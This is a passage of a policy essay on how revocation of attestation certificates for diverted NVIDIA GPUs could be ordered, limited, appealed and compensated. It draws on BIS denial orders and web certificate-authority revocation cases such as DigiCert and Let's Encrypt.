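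BIS has the best claim to lawful authority, and it knows which exports it has licensed. But it is a small agency, and spending one hour of staff time on each of the 466,000 diverted chips in Epoch AI's median estimate would take about 230 staff-years. Its decisions are also political, so a permanent revocation could easily outlast the policy behind it. For example, its move to case-by-case review of H200 sales to China, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), came five weeks after an announcement by President Trump.

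A court would be the fairest candidate because it would hear the owner's side and give reasons. An extra month of deliberation gives the holder only about 2% of a chip's four-year life, so the usual objection, that courts are slow, is less serious than the problem that the holder may be a shell company abroad that never appears in court.

The host country's government can send police into the building that houses the chips and give orders to local cloud providers. But it may want the chips to stay, because they bring in investment and tax revenue.

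Revocation orders might seem more neutral coming from an international body than from any one government. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes an International AI Agency, modelled on the nuclear inspectorate, and a Secure Chips Agreement. The agreement would start with unique chip identities and a registry, then add records of who has held each chip, random audits and finally features built into the chips. Only countries that complied with the agency's safeguards could import the most advanced chips. The paper argues that AI chips suit such a regime because many steps in their supply chain involve only one to three companies, whereas each controlled nuclear-related product has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Scher and Thiergart add that export controls concentrate computing power, so fewer governments must take part. However, building these institutions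 could take decades. China, where many of the diverted chips have gone, would also have to accept the agency's judgement or stay outside the agreement.

### Temporary denial orders

The closest thing BIS has to a quick cut-off is the temporary denial order, which takes away a person's or company's right to take part in exports covered by the EAR. The procedure in eCFR's *Temporary denials* runs as follows:

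1. BIS asks the Assistant Secretary for an order. It may do so *ex parte*, meaning without the other side present.
2. BIS must show that the order is necessary in the public interest to prevent an "imminent" violation.
3. The Assistant Secretary can issue the order for up to 180 days.
4. If BIS wants a renewal, it must ask at least 20 days before the order expires. The company can then object in writing and ask for a hearing.
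5. A renewal lasts up to another 180 days, or up to a year if there is a pattern of repeated or continuing violations. The number of renewals has no limit.

BIS can establish that a violation is "imminent" by showing that it is likely, without showing when it will happen. To show likelihood, BIS can point to an earlier violation that was significant, deliberate or covert, rather than technical or negligent. The replica servers in the alleged Super Micro scheme would be strong evidence of such a violation.

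The official who decides on a revocation is not very independent of the investigators. BIS's Office of Export Enforcement makes the request, and the assistant secretary for export enforcement decides. According to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026), David Peters held that post in February 2026 and told Congress that the US was stepping up its efforts against chip smuggling.

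These orders can reach across borders and last for years. A Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) order named parties in Florida, Uzbekistan, Russia, Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and Serbia. The order against Mahan Airways, an Iranian airline, began in March 2008 as a 180-day order, and the bureau was still renewing it in 2024. A Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) rule change allowed one-year renewals. If revocations followed the same pattern, a temporary hold could easily outlast the chip.

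### Whether BIS could compel NVIDIA

A temporary denial order probably couldn't force NVIDIA to revoke a certificate. It takes export privileges away from the company it names and warns others to stop dealing with that company. It doesn't list chips or require a third party to change its records. BIS could in theory name NVIDIA itself, but it would have to show that NVIDIA was likely to break the export rules, and the order would threaten NVIDIA's whole export business.

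BIS could also make a less direct argument from the standard terms of a denial order, which forbid others to service certain goods in the denied company's possession and define servicing to include testing. BIS might say that NVIDIA tests a GPU whenever its attestation service checks one. If that reading held, NVIDIA would have to stop answering queries about that company's chips, and strict verifiers would reject the chips much as if they were revoked. The reading seems untested, and NVIDIA would still have to work out which queries concerned the denied company's chips.

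A court might also be able to order a revocation. The All Writs Act of 1789 lets federal courts require third parties to help carry out their orders. In 2016 the FBI relied on it to seek Apple's help in unlocking a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple resisted, and the government dropped the request after finding another way in, so the case didn't settle how far the power goes. Changing one status record would burden NVIDIA far less than writing new software would have burdened Apple. But the government would first need a case in which revoking the chip helped carry out an order the court had already made.

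Licence conditions look the most practical. BIS could approve NVIDIA's exports on condition that the company revokes any exported chip that BIS later shows was diverted. The November 2026 rule requires licences for many more sales, so such a condition could cover a large share of new chips. It wouldn't cover chips already sold, and if a server maker exported the chips, the licence might bind the server maker rather than NVIDIA. Congress could fill these gaps, but the June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act doesn't.

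### Deadlines for web issuers

Revocation on the web usually needs no order, because the industry has agreed the grounds and deadlines in advance. CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements* apply to every authority in a publicly trusted chain. Under *Reasons for Revoking a Subscriber Certificate*, an issuer must revoke a certificate within 24 hours if the website's owner requests it, if the owner says the original application was unauthorised, or if there is evidence that the private key has leaked. The issuer has five days for other problems, such as a certificate that broke the Forum's rules when it was created. The CA/Browser Forum (2018) rewrote these deadlines through a ballot that a Mozilla employee proposed and people from two issuers endorsed.

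Issuers don't always comply. In May 2024 DigiCert, a large issuer, admitted on Mozilla Bugzilla, a public site for reporting such failures, that it would miss the five-day deadline for revoking some faulty certificates. A later report on the site, *DigiCert*, describes major customers struggling to replace certificates within 24 hours. DigiCert asked the team that decides which issuers Chrome trusts what it thought of a delay. The team replied that it had no authority to grant exceptions, because the rules were a consensus that no single organisation owned, and left DigiCert to weigh the risks.

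A similar code for chips would have two weaknesses. First, web issuers can often confirm the grounds for revocation themselves, for instance by testing a leaked key, but whether a chip was diverted may depend on disputed shipping records or on the meaning of an export rule. Second, browser makers can punish a web issuer by no longer trusting its certificates, which sends its customers to a competitor, but a cloud that stopped trusting NVIDIA's root would lose attestation on every NVIDIA GPU it owned.

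A deadline could still be useful if it ran from a valid order rather than from the first suspicion. The body giving the order could take as long as it needed to examine the evidence. NVIDIA might then have 24 hours to carry out the order, which would stop it from quietly protecting a good customer.

### Foreign distrust

Foreign buyers have reason to worry about the US government holding a revocation power, because American policy on these chips keeps changing. In January 2025 the outgoing administration issued worldwide limits on chip exports, and in May its successor said it wouldn't enforce them. In 2026 BIS eased some sales to China, then tightened its guidance on Chinese-owned buyers and extended its controls to remote access. Until now, such changes have mostly affected future purchases and new customers. A revocation power would let the US government also apply them to machines that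 a foreign company had already paid for.

China has objected to the chip controls in general terms. In July 2026 Chow quoted Liu Chang, the spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, as saying that the US should stop "politicising, weaponising and ideologising" trade and technology, and as warning against "arbitrary disruption" of supply chains. The statement covered the Chip Security Act and two other bills and didn't mention revocation, but Beijing is unlikely to welcome a power to revoke chips when it already objects to tracking them.

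A revoked GPU keeps computing, so for now the US government couldn't use revocation to shut down a foreign data centre. That threat would become much more serious if drivers or licence servers stopped working with revoked chips. Anything that makes revocation more effective against smugglers also gives lawful foreign buyers more reason to fear it.

### Limits on each order

One safeguard is to require every order to state its grounds, the evidence for them and the authority behind it. Another is to limit how many chips one order may cover. With a limit of 1,000, an official who wanted to cut off a lawful cloud with 100,000 GPUs would need 100 orders, each with its own evidence. The limit would also slow action against real smugglers, but the delay seems tolerable. The $510 million of servers in the Super Micro allegations would hold about 10,000 GPUs, at roughly $50,000 per GPU including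 its share of the server, and revoking them would take about ten orders. The limit must also apply to certificates higher in the chain, or one order against a provisioner could cut off far more than 1,000 chips.

A public log would make secret revocations harder:

1. Before a revocation takes effect, the signer adds an entry to a log that nobody can alter unnoticed. The entry gives the certificate's serial number, the date, the ground and the authority that ordered it.
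2. The log returns a signed receipt, which NVIDIA attaches to its "revoked" answers.
3. A verifier that receives such an answer without a receipt reports it.
4. Outsiders count the entries and look for suspicious patterns, such as a sudden rise in one country during a trade dispute.

But the log could also warn smugglers. One solution is to publish a coded fingerprint of each entry immediately and the details some months later. Temporary denial orders offer a precedent. They are public, but BIS words them to protect investigations and business secrets. The log would also have to count "unknown" and missing answers, or NVIDIA could cut off a chip without leaving an entry.

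### Splitting the signing key

Logs reveal abuse only after it has happened, but joint signing could prevent some of it by requiring several parties to approve each revocation. In a threshold signature scheme, each party holds a share of the signing key, and a set number of them can produce a signature together without assembling the whole key. The result looks like an ordinary signature, so verifiers could check it in the usual way.

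Suppose each signer wrongly approves 10% of unjustified requests and wrongly refuses 10% of justified ones, and that their mistakes are independent:

| Signatures needed | Unjustified requests approved | Justified requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One signer alone | 10% | 10% |
| Any two of three | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All three | 0.1% | 27.1% |

Whether requiring two of three signatures is a good compromise depends on who the signers are. If they are BIS, NVIDIA and a panel of foreign experts, and NVIDIA always signs whatever BIS signs, BIS alone decides every case and the error rates go back to 10%. At least two of the three signers should therefore be beyond the control of any one government.

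NVIDIA's live status service doesn't suit joint signing, because the server signs a fresh answer to each query and a panel can't consider every one. A jointly signed list, published once a day, would work better. A chip would stay in good standing unless its number appeared on the list, so NVIDIA couldn't cut it off by withholding an answer. Any two signers could keep publishing the list if the third refused. But NVIDIA would have to change its verifiers to use the list instead of the live service, and a dissatisfied government can't make that change itself.

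Splitting a key also protects it against theft, because a thief who stole only one share of a two-of-three key couldn't revoke anything. Hackers who broke into NVIDIA in 2022 took two of its code-signing certificates, and criminals then used them to sign malware, according to Tom's Hardware's *Leaked Nvidia Code-Signing Certificate Now Being Used by Malware*. Those certificates weren't for device identities, but the theft shows that NVIDIA can lose control of valuable signing material.

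### When Malaysia and BIS disagree

Suppose a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia received 2,000 Blackwell GPUs in February 2026 and installed them in a data centre there. Malaysia says the import was lawful. BIS says the seller needed a licence because the parent company is Chinese, and asks NVIDIA to revoke the chips' identities.

The example is close to a real dispute. BIS says this licence requirement dates from November 2023 (Quartz, 2026). But NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* traces the confusion to the Commerce Department's own announcement in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the worldwide limits. Some sellers may have honestly believed that the subsidiary could buy the chips.

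Both governments agree on where the GPUs are and who owns them, so a location check can't settle the matter. A temporary denial order would be hard to justify if the subsidiary had bought openly and relied on that announcement, since its violation would look more technical than covert. Revocation would also go further than BIS's May 2026 guidance. NTD reports that the guidance neither required data centres to stop using the chips nor barred others from servicing them, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig describes a limited temporary reprieve for genuine data centres.

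If NVIDIA revoked the chips anyway, Malaysia could tell local clouds and tenants to ignore any revocation labelled "diverted". It might also certify the chips itself, if NVIDIA's GPUs accepted outside certificates like the devices the Open Compute Project describes. A Malaysian hospital could then accept a chip based on the Malaysian certificate, while an American AI developer's key-release service refused it. The subsidiary would lose some foreign business but keep most of its local business.

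It seems better to leave these certificates valid while the governments argue. BIS knows where the GPUs are, so it loses little by waiting, and it can still block the subsidiary's next purchase. Even a hold would be too strong, because NVIDIA's verifier rejects held certificates by default.

The answer should be different if the governments disagree about the facts. Suppose Malaysia insists that the GPUs are near Kuala Lumpur, but the chips have replied quickly to a landmark in Hong Kong. Malaysia could settle the question within days by letting inspectors test the chips' keys in the data centre. If it refused for, say, 14 days, the other signers should be able to impose a hold without its consent. Otherwise, a government could protect a smuggler by withholding its signature.

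## Appeal, reinstatement and compensation

Suppose a cloud company in Japan owns 1,000 H100s and rents them to hospitals and AI developers, some of whom insist on attestation. One morning their key-release services start refusing the GPUs, because NVIDIA has revoked all 1,000 certificates and labelled the chips as diverted. The company is honest, and this could have happened in several ways:

| Cause | Example | What would settle it |
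|---|---|---|
| Clerical error | An investigator mistypes the start of a range of serial numbers | Comparing the investigator's list with the maker's records |
| Unrecorded resale | The first owner, in Singapore, sold the GPUs lawfully but told nobody | Invoices and any export licence |
| False location alarm | A landmark's registered position is wrong | Testing the GPUs' keys in the company's data centre |
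| Innocent purchase | Smugglers did divert the GPUs, and the company later bought them in good faith | Nothing, since the chips were diverted |

NVIDIA is right that an innocent buyer's chips were diverted, so the dispute is over how to treat the buyer. In the other cases, the company holding the chips needs a quick way to get its certificates back.

### Notice

The company will probably hear about the revocation from a customer, because NVIDIA may not know who owns a GPU that has passed through two resellers and so may have nobody to warn. NVIDIA doesn't appear to publish a procedure for appealing against a revocation. Its troubleshooting guide sends users with unsolved problems to a public page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A company accused of handling smuggled chips may not want to plead its case there.

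When NVIDIA knows the owner, it could warn them, say, 14 days before the revocation takes effect. Such a delay would be reckless for a leaked key, but it would give the holder of a diverted chip only 14 more days of attested use, about 1% of a four-year life. The main exception is when a warning would tip off suspects.

### Three million certificates and a court order

In two cases from the web, an issuer had to revoke honest customers' certificates in bulk because of its own mistake.

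A domain's owner can publish a CAA record naming the issuers allowed to certify the domain, and issuers must check this record shortly before they issue a certificate. On 29 February 2020, Let's Encrypt found that when a request covered several domain names that needed rechecking, its software checked one of them repeatedly instead of checking each one. According to Let's Encrypt's *2020.02.29 CAA Rechecking Bug* (2020), it stopped issuing certificates within two minutes of confirming the bug and had a fix about two hours later. The bug had probably been there since July 2019. Let's Encrypt (2020) counted 3,048,289 affected certificates, about 2.6% of its active total.

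Industry rules required Let's Encrypt to revoke all three million certificates by 5 March. Automatic renewal helped customers replace more than 1.7 million within 48 hours, and Let's Encrypt revoked the old ones. It also revoked 445 certificates it considered most urgent because the domains' records did not allow it to issue them. It expected to leave more than a million others in place past the deadline, because revoking them might have broken many websites. The rules treated all the certificates alike, although only about one in 6,850 belonged to the most urgent group.

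Let's Encrypt could delay revocation because its certificates expire after 90 days. A chip maker that postponed a revocation would have to return to it later, because a GPU's certificate practically never expires.

The second case went to court. In July 2024 DigiCert found that it had left an underscore out of a code that some customers used to prove they controlled their domains. The rules gave it 24 hours to revoke the affected certificates. According to DigiCert's account on Mozilla Bugzilla, it notified customers at 22:36 UTC on 29 July, and the problem affected 83,267 website certificates. CISA's *DigiCert Certificate Revocations* (2024), a bulletin from the US cybersecurity agency, warned of temporary disruption to websites and other services.

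One customer, Alegeus, runs online portals that American companies use to manage employee benefits. It sued DigiCert in Utah for breach of contract and asked for a temporary restraining order, which keeps things as they are until a judge can consider the dispute properly. Heise's *DigiCert: Customer seeks to exchange certificates later and defends in court* reports that Alegeus won a delay of up to seven days. The timeline in CA/Browser Forum's *Dealing with TROs* (2025) shows that it got the order about 20 hours after the revocation notice and less than four hours before DigiCert's deadline.

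Fifty-one minutes later, by its own account, DigiCert decided to allow other customers a delay too, until 3 August. It had also been hearing from browser makers and customers about the risk to critical infrastructure. At first it planned to help only customers in exceptional circumstances, and it asked each one for an account number, its reasons and a completion date (DigiCert, 2024). So many applied that staff couldn't judge the requests while also helping customers replace certificates. On 1 August DigiCert extended the delay to everyone who hadn't finished, and it completed the revocations on the evening of 3 August.

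DigiCert also had trouble reaching customers. Some took its email for phishing, and others said they never received it. A banner in DigiCert's own system reached only those who logged in.

The main lesson is that a short deadline works only if the customer can act before it expires. Many website owners installed new certificates within two days, but the owner of a wrongly revoked GPU can't replace its built-in identity, so a 24-hour deadline would give the owner almost no chance to avoid the loss. An issuer should also decide in advance who qualifies for a delay, because DigiCert tried to do so during the emergency and failed.

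Some people drew the opposite lesson. One commenter on Bugzilla argued that DigiCert should have revoked the certificates first and told customers afterwards, which would have avoided the court case. In *Lawyers, (no) Guns, and Money and the CA system*, a mailing-list thread that Watson Ladd started in 2024, Matt Palmer proposed changing customer agreements so that courts would reject such requests. That makes sense on the web, where an issuer that gave way to every customer could hardly enforce the rules. With diverted chips, delay does less harm and a mistake is harder to repair, so the case for letting a court or reviewer intervene is much stronger.

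### Asking a court for time

The Japanese company might seek an order like the one Alegeus got. As the CA/Browser Forum explains, it would have to show that:

1. It will probably suffer irreparable harm without the order.
2. It will probably win the case.
3. The balance of hardship favours it.
4. The order is in the public interest.

Lost rent is weak evidence of irreparable harm, because a court can usually compensate for it with money. The company would have a stronger case if it could show that it is about to lose its customers for good. The US government might also argue that national security outweighs the company's interest, and American judges tend to defer to the government on national security.

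Alegeus also had the advantage of going to court before the revocation. The Japanese company learned of its revocation afterwards, so it needs a court order to undo it. NVIDIA can properly comply with that order only if it made the revocation reversible.

### Lifting a hold

RFC 5280 lets an issuer lift a hold but not reverse any other kind of revocation. After lifting a hold, the issuer leaves the certificate out of its next complete revocation list. If it also publishes delta CRLs, which list only changes, it marks the certificate there as *removeFromCRL*. Entries for other kinds of revocation must stay on the list, which for a GPU means practically for ever.

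In a live status answer, it is easy to miss whether a revocation is temporary or permanent. *X.509 Internet Public Key Infrastructure Online Certificate Status Protocol* (Santesson, Myers and colleagues, 2013) defines "revoked" to cover both, so a verifier must also read the reason to tell them apart.

Software doesn't necessarily enforce the rule that revocation is permanent. NVIDIA could change its server's answer back to "good", and a verifier that sent a new query would probably accept the GPU. In 2007, a developer of Mozilla's security library proposed that the library should keep any "revoked" answer permanently. KaiE, in *Do not expire OCSP responses that say "revoked"*, asked what would happen if a bug made an issuer's server report all its certificates as revoked. A colleague answered that the issuer would have to replace every one, because the standard allows un-revoking only after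 a hold. At the time, though, the library used the server's most recent answer.

NVIDIA shouldn't rely on this, because if it sometimes reversed permanent revocations, a hospital couldn't be sure that a chip with a leaked key would stay revoked. Instead, every revocation for diversion should start as a hold and become permanent only once the time for an appeal has passed. The hold needs its own limit, perhaps 60 days, because otherwise it could last for the life of the chip.

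Entrust notes that the industry's rules forbid holds on website certificates, and Mozilla adds that they forbid removing a revocation before the certificate expires. Those rules don't cover NVIDIA's device certificates.

A hold could also let some customers stay with the company during the review. NVIDIA's *Quick Start Guide* describes an option for accepting certificates that are on hold. If that option covers the GPU's own certificate, a hospital that had seen the company's invoices could choose to keep using the GPUs. Other customers would continue to refuse them by default.

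### A new certificate for the same key

If NVIDIA has already revoked the certificates permanently, it might be able to issue new ones. A revocation applies to a certificate's serial number, not its key, so NVIDIA could certify the key in each H100 again under a new serial number. This would be safe if the revocation was a clerical error, but not if the key had leaked, because anyone holding the leaked key would have a valid identity again.

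The new certificate would still have to reach the verifier. The verifier currently gets the device's certificate from the GPU, so NVIDIA would need a tool to replace the stored copy, if the hardware allows that. Or the verifier could download the new certificate from NVIDIA, much as it already uses its own copy of the root. The GPU's attestation key wouldn't have to change, since the device key that certifies it would be the same.

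NVIDIA is not known to have published a procedure for this. If an authority at the factory certifies each GPU, as one does for NVIDIA's switch trays, the company might have to set up a new issuer for chips already in use. Google's remote provisioning of Android phones suggests that this is practical, at least for devices designed for it.

### Old "revoked" answers

Verifiers won't all accept a reinstated GPU at the same time. If NVIDIA lifts the hold at noon on Tuesday, a verifier that sends a fresh query for every check will accept the GPU immediately. One that stored a "revoked" answer at 11:59 may reject it until 11:59 on Wednesday, if the answer is valid for 24 hours, as NVIDIA's sample is. Santesson and colleagues require software to stop accepting an answer once its next update is due, so a site that stores answers on its own premises should also accept the GPU again within about a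 day, if it keeps collecting new answers.

Private blocklists could keep blocking reinstated GPUs for much longer. A marketplace that copied the GPUs' identifiers onto its own list might never check NVIDIA's records again, and a new certificate wouldn't help if the identifier stayed the same. NVIDIA could publish a signed list of reinstated chips, which the GPUs' owner could show to marketplaces, lenders and buyers.

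### Appeals against BIS

If NVIDIA revoked the certificates on its own initiative, the appeal procedures in the EAR probably won't help, because BIS has taken no action to appeal against. If BIS was behind the revocation, the company might be able to use one of these procedures, though none was designed for chips:

- *General appeals.* Someone directly harmed by an administrative action of BIS can appeal to the Under Secretary who heads it, normally within 45 days. The action stays in force in the meantime unless the Under Secretary suspends it.
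- *Temporary denial orders.* A company under such an order can appeal at any time to an administrative law judge, who has 10 working days to make a recommendation. The Under Secretary then has five working days to decide.
- *The Entity List.* A listed company can ask a committee of several government departments to remove it. The committee needs only a majority to add a company but must be unanimous to remove one, and the EAR allow no further appeal.

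The 15-working-day timetable for denial orders is a good model for chips because it takes only about three weeks. The weakness of the process is that the head of BIS makes the final decision. The courts offer limited help. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts BIS from most of the ordinary law on judicial review of agency decisions, so a company usually has to argue that BIS violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers.

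The Entity List's voting rule would be a bad model for reinstating chips. If one department could block a reinstatement, an honest owner might have to prove its innocence to every department.

### Claims for money

The company might sue NVIDIA, but it may have no contract with NVIDIA if it bought the GPUs from a reseller. Suppliers' terms commonly exclude lost profits, and they may allow the revocation. A DigiCert agreement quoted on Mozilla Bugzilla lets DigiCert revoke a certificate without notice if it "reasonably believes" that one of nine grounds applies. One ground is that the customer has been added to a government list of prohibited parties or operates from a place that US law prohibits. A chip maker could easily adopt a similar clause for diversion. The clause would protect the maker if it reasonably relied on misleading evidence, but perhaps not if an employee mistyped a serial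 number.

The company could instead claim that the US government took its property. The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use, but the company still has the GPUs, and they still work. It would have to argue that the government's restrictions on their use were severe enough to amount to a taking. To decide this, courts usually weigh the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action.

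Compensation is harder to win in export cases. In *B-West Imports v. United States* (1996), a federal appeals court rejected a claim by arms importers whose permits the government had revoked, partly because people in that trade should expect such controls. Buyers of restricted accelerators should arguably expect them too. It is also unclear how far the Fifth Amendment protects a foreign company's property outside the United States.

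The owner's claim would be weaker still if BIS had only asked NVIDIA informally to act. In *A & D Auto Sales v. United States* (2014), which concerned car dealers who lost their franchises during the government's rescue of the car industry, the same court held that the government may be liable if it coerced a private company. A formal order would make coercion easier to prove, which is another reason to require written orders.

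### Thirty days without certificates

An appeal that takes three weeks, plus some time to prepare it, could easily keep the GPUs revoked for 30 days. The lost rent is

*number of GPUs × hours × hourly rent × share of rent lost*

At the $3 per GPU-hour assumed in the earlier neocloud example, the company could lose at most 1,000 GPUs × 720 hours × $3, or about $2.2 million. But the GPUs can still compute after revocation, so the company would lose only the rent from customers who require attestation. If that is a tenth of the total, the loss is about $216,000.

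The company might switch off all the GPUs anyway. It knows that it is honest, but it can't rule out that someone smuggled the chips before it bought them until it has traced its supplier's records. If they were smuggled, continuing to rent them out could violate General Prohibition Ten. The company could therefore lose more from having its chips labeled "diverted" than from the technical effect of the revocation.

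If a mistaken revocation were permanent and reduced each GPU's resale value by $5,000, the company would lose $5 million on top of the rent and might have to give its lenders more collateral.

### Who should pay

Making the government pay seems fair when it ordered the revocation, since the public is supposed to benefit from export controls. It might not make officials much more careful, though, because a central Treasury fund, rather than the agency that made the mistake, pays most court awards against the United States.

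NVIDIA can best prevent clerical errors because it holds the records that match chips to certificates. But if it had to pay for every wrongful revocation and nothing for the diverted chips it failed to revoke, it would have a strong reason never to revoke.

Sometimes an accuser is at fault, such as a rival cloud company that sends BIS a false tip. An accuser who lies should pay compensation, but making honest informants liable for their mistakes would be dangerous. The reports about DeepSeek's chips depended on informants, and few people would come forward if a mistake could cost them $2 million.

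An insurance pool for wrongly revoked chips would be cheap. Suppose NVIDIA revokes 10,000 chips a year, 5% of them wrongly, and each mistake lasts 30 days. At $3 an hour per GPU, the owners of the 500 wrongly revoked GPUs would lose about $1.1 million in rent. A charge of just over $1 on each of a million new chips would cover that. Even if the true cost were 20 times as high, the charge would be about $22 on a chip priced at $25,000 or more.

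But if the pool always bore the loss, nobody would have much reason to avoid mistakes. It seems best for the pool to compensate the owner quickly, at a fixed daily rate, so that the owner doesn't have to wait years for the others to settle who was to blame. The pool would then recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as NVIDIA for a mistyped serial number or the government for an order based on weak evidence. If nobody was careless, the pool would bear the loss.

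### An innocent buyer of diverted chips

Now suppose the 1,000 GPUs really were diverted. Smugglers took them to a forbidden buyer, who later sold them through a dealer to the Japanese company. The company paid the market price, asked for the sales history and received convincing forgeries.

American law has often been hard on innocent owners. In *Bennis v. Michigan* (1996), the Supreme Court allowed a state to confiscate a car without compensating a co-owner who hadn't known that her husband was using it for a crime. Since Congress softened the federal rules in 2000, they have protected buyers in many confiscation cases if they paid for the property and had no reason to suspect anything, but this protection does not cover several customs and export laws.

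The insurance pool shouldn't pay this company, because NVIDIA made no mistake. The company's claim is against the dealer who sold it chips with a false history, but it may recover nothing if the dealer has disappeared.

Revoking a diverted chip is meant to deny it to a forbidden user, and these GPUs now belong to a lawful one. Refusing to reinstate them would punish the company without making smuggling much harder. It would also discourage other honest buyers from reporting suspicious chips, since reporting would only destroy the chips' value.

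Smugglers could exploit reinstatement by selling diverted chips to a front company, which would plead innocence, have the chips reinstated and resell them at full price. Reinstatement should therefore require BIS to approve the company as the chips' holder, which BIS may need to do anyway before the company can lawfully use them. The company should also have to accept regular location checks, identify the dealer, and hand over its messages and payment records, so that a front company could not get chips reinstated without exposing its own supplier.

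Good faith shouldn't be enough for reinstatement if the buyer is itself a forbidden user. A company in Shenzhen may sincerely believe that its H100s are legal, but reinstating them would put certified chips where the export rules are meant to keep them out. A lawful buyer also shouldn't expect the same leniency twice, because a company that returned to the same dealer after the first revocation could hardly claim that it had no reason for suspicion.
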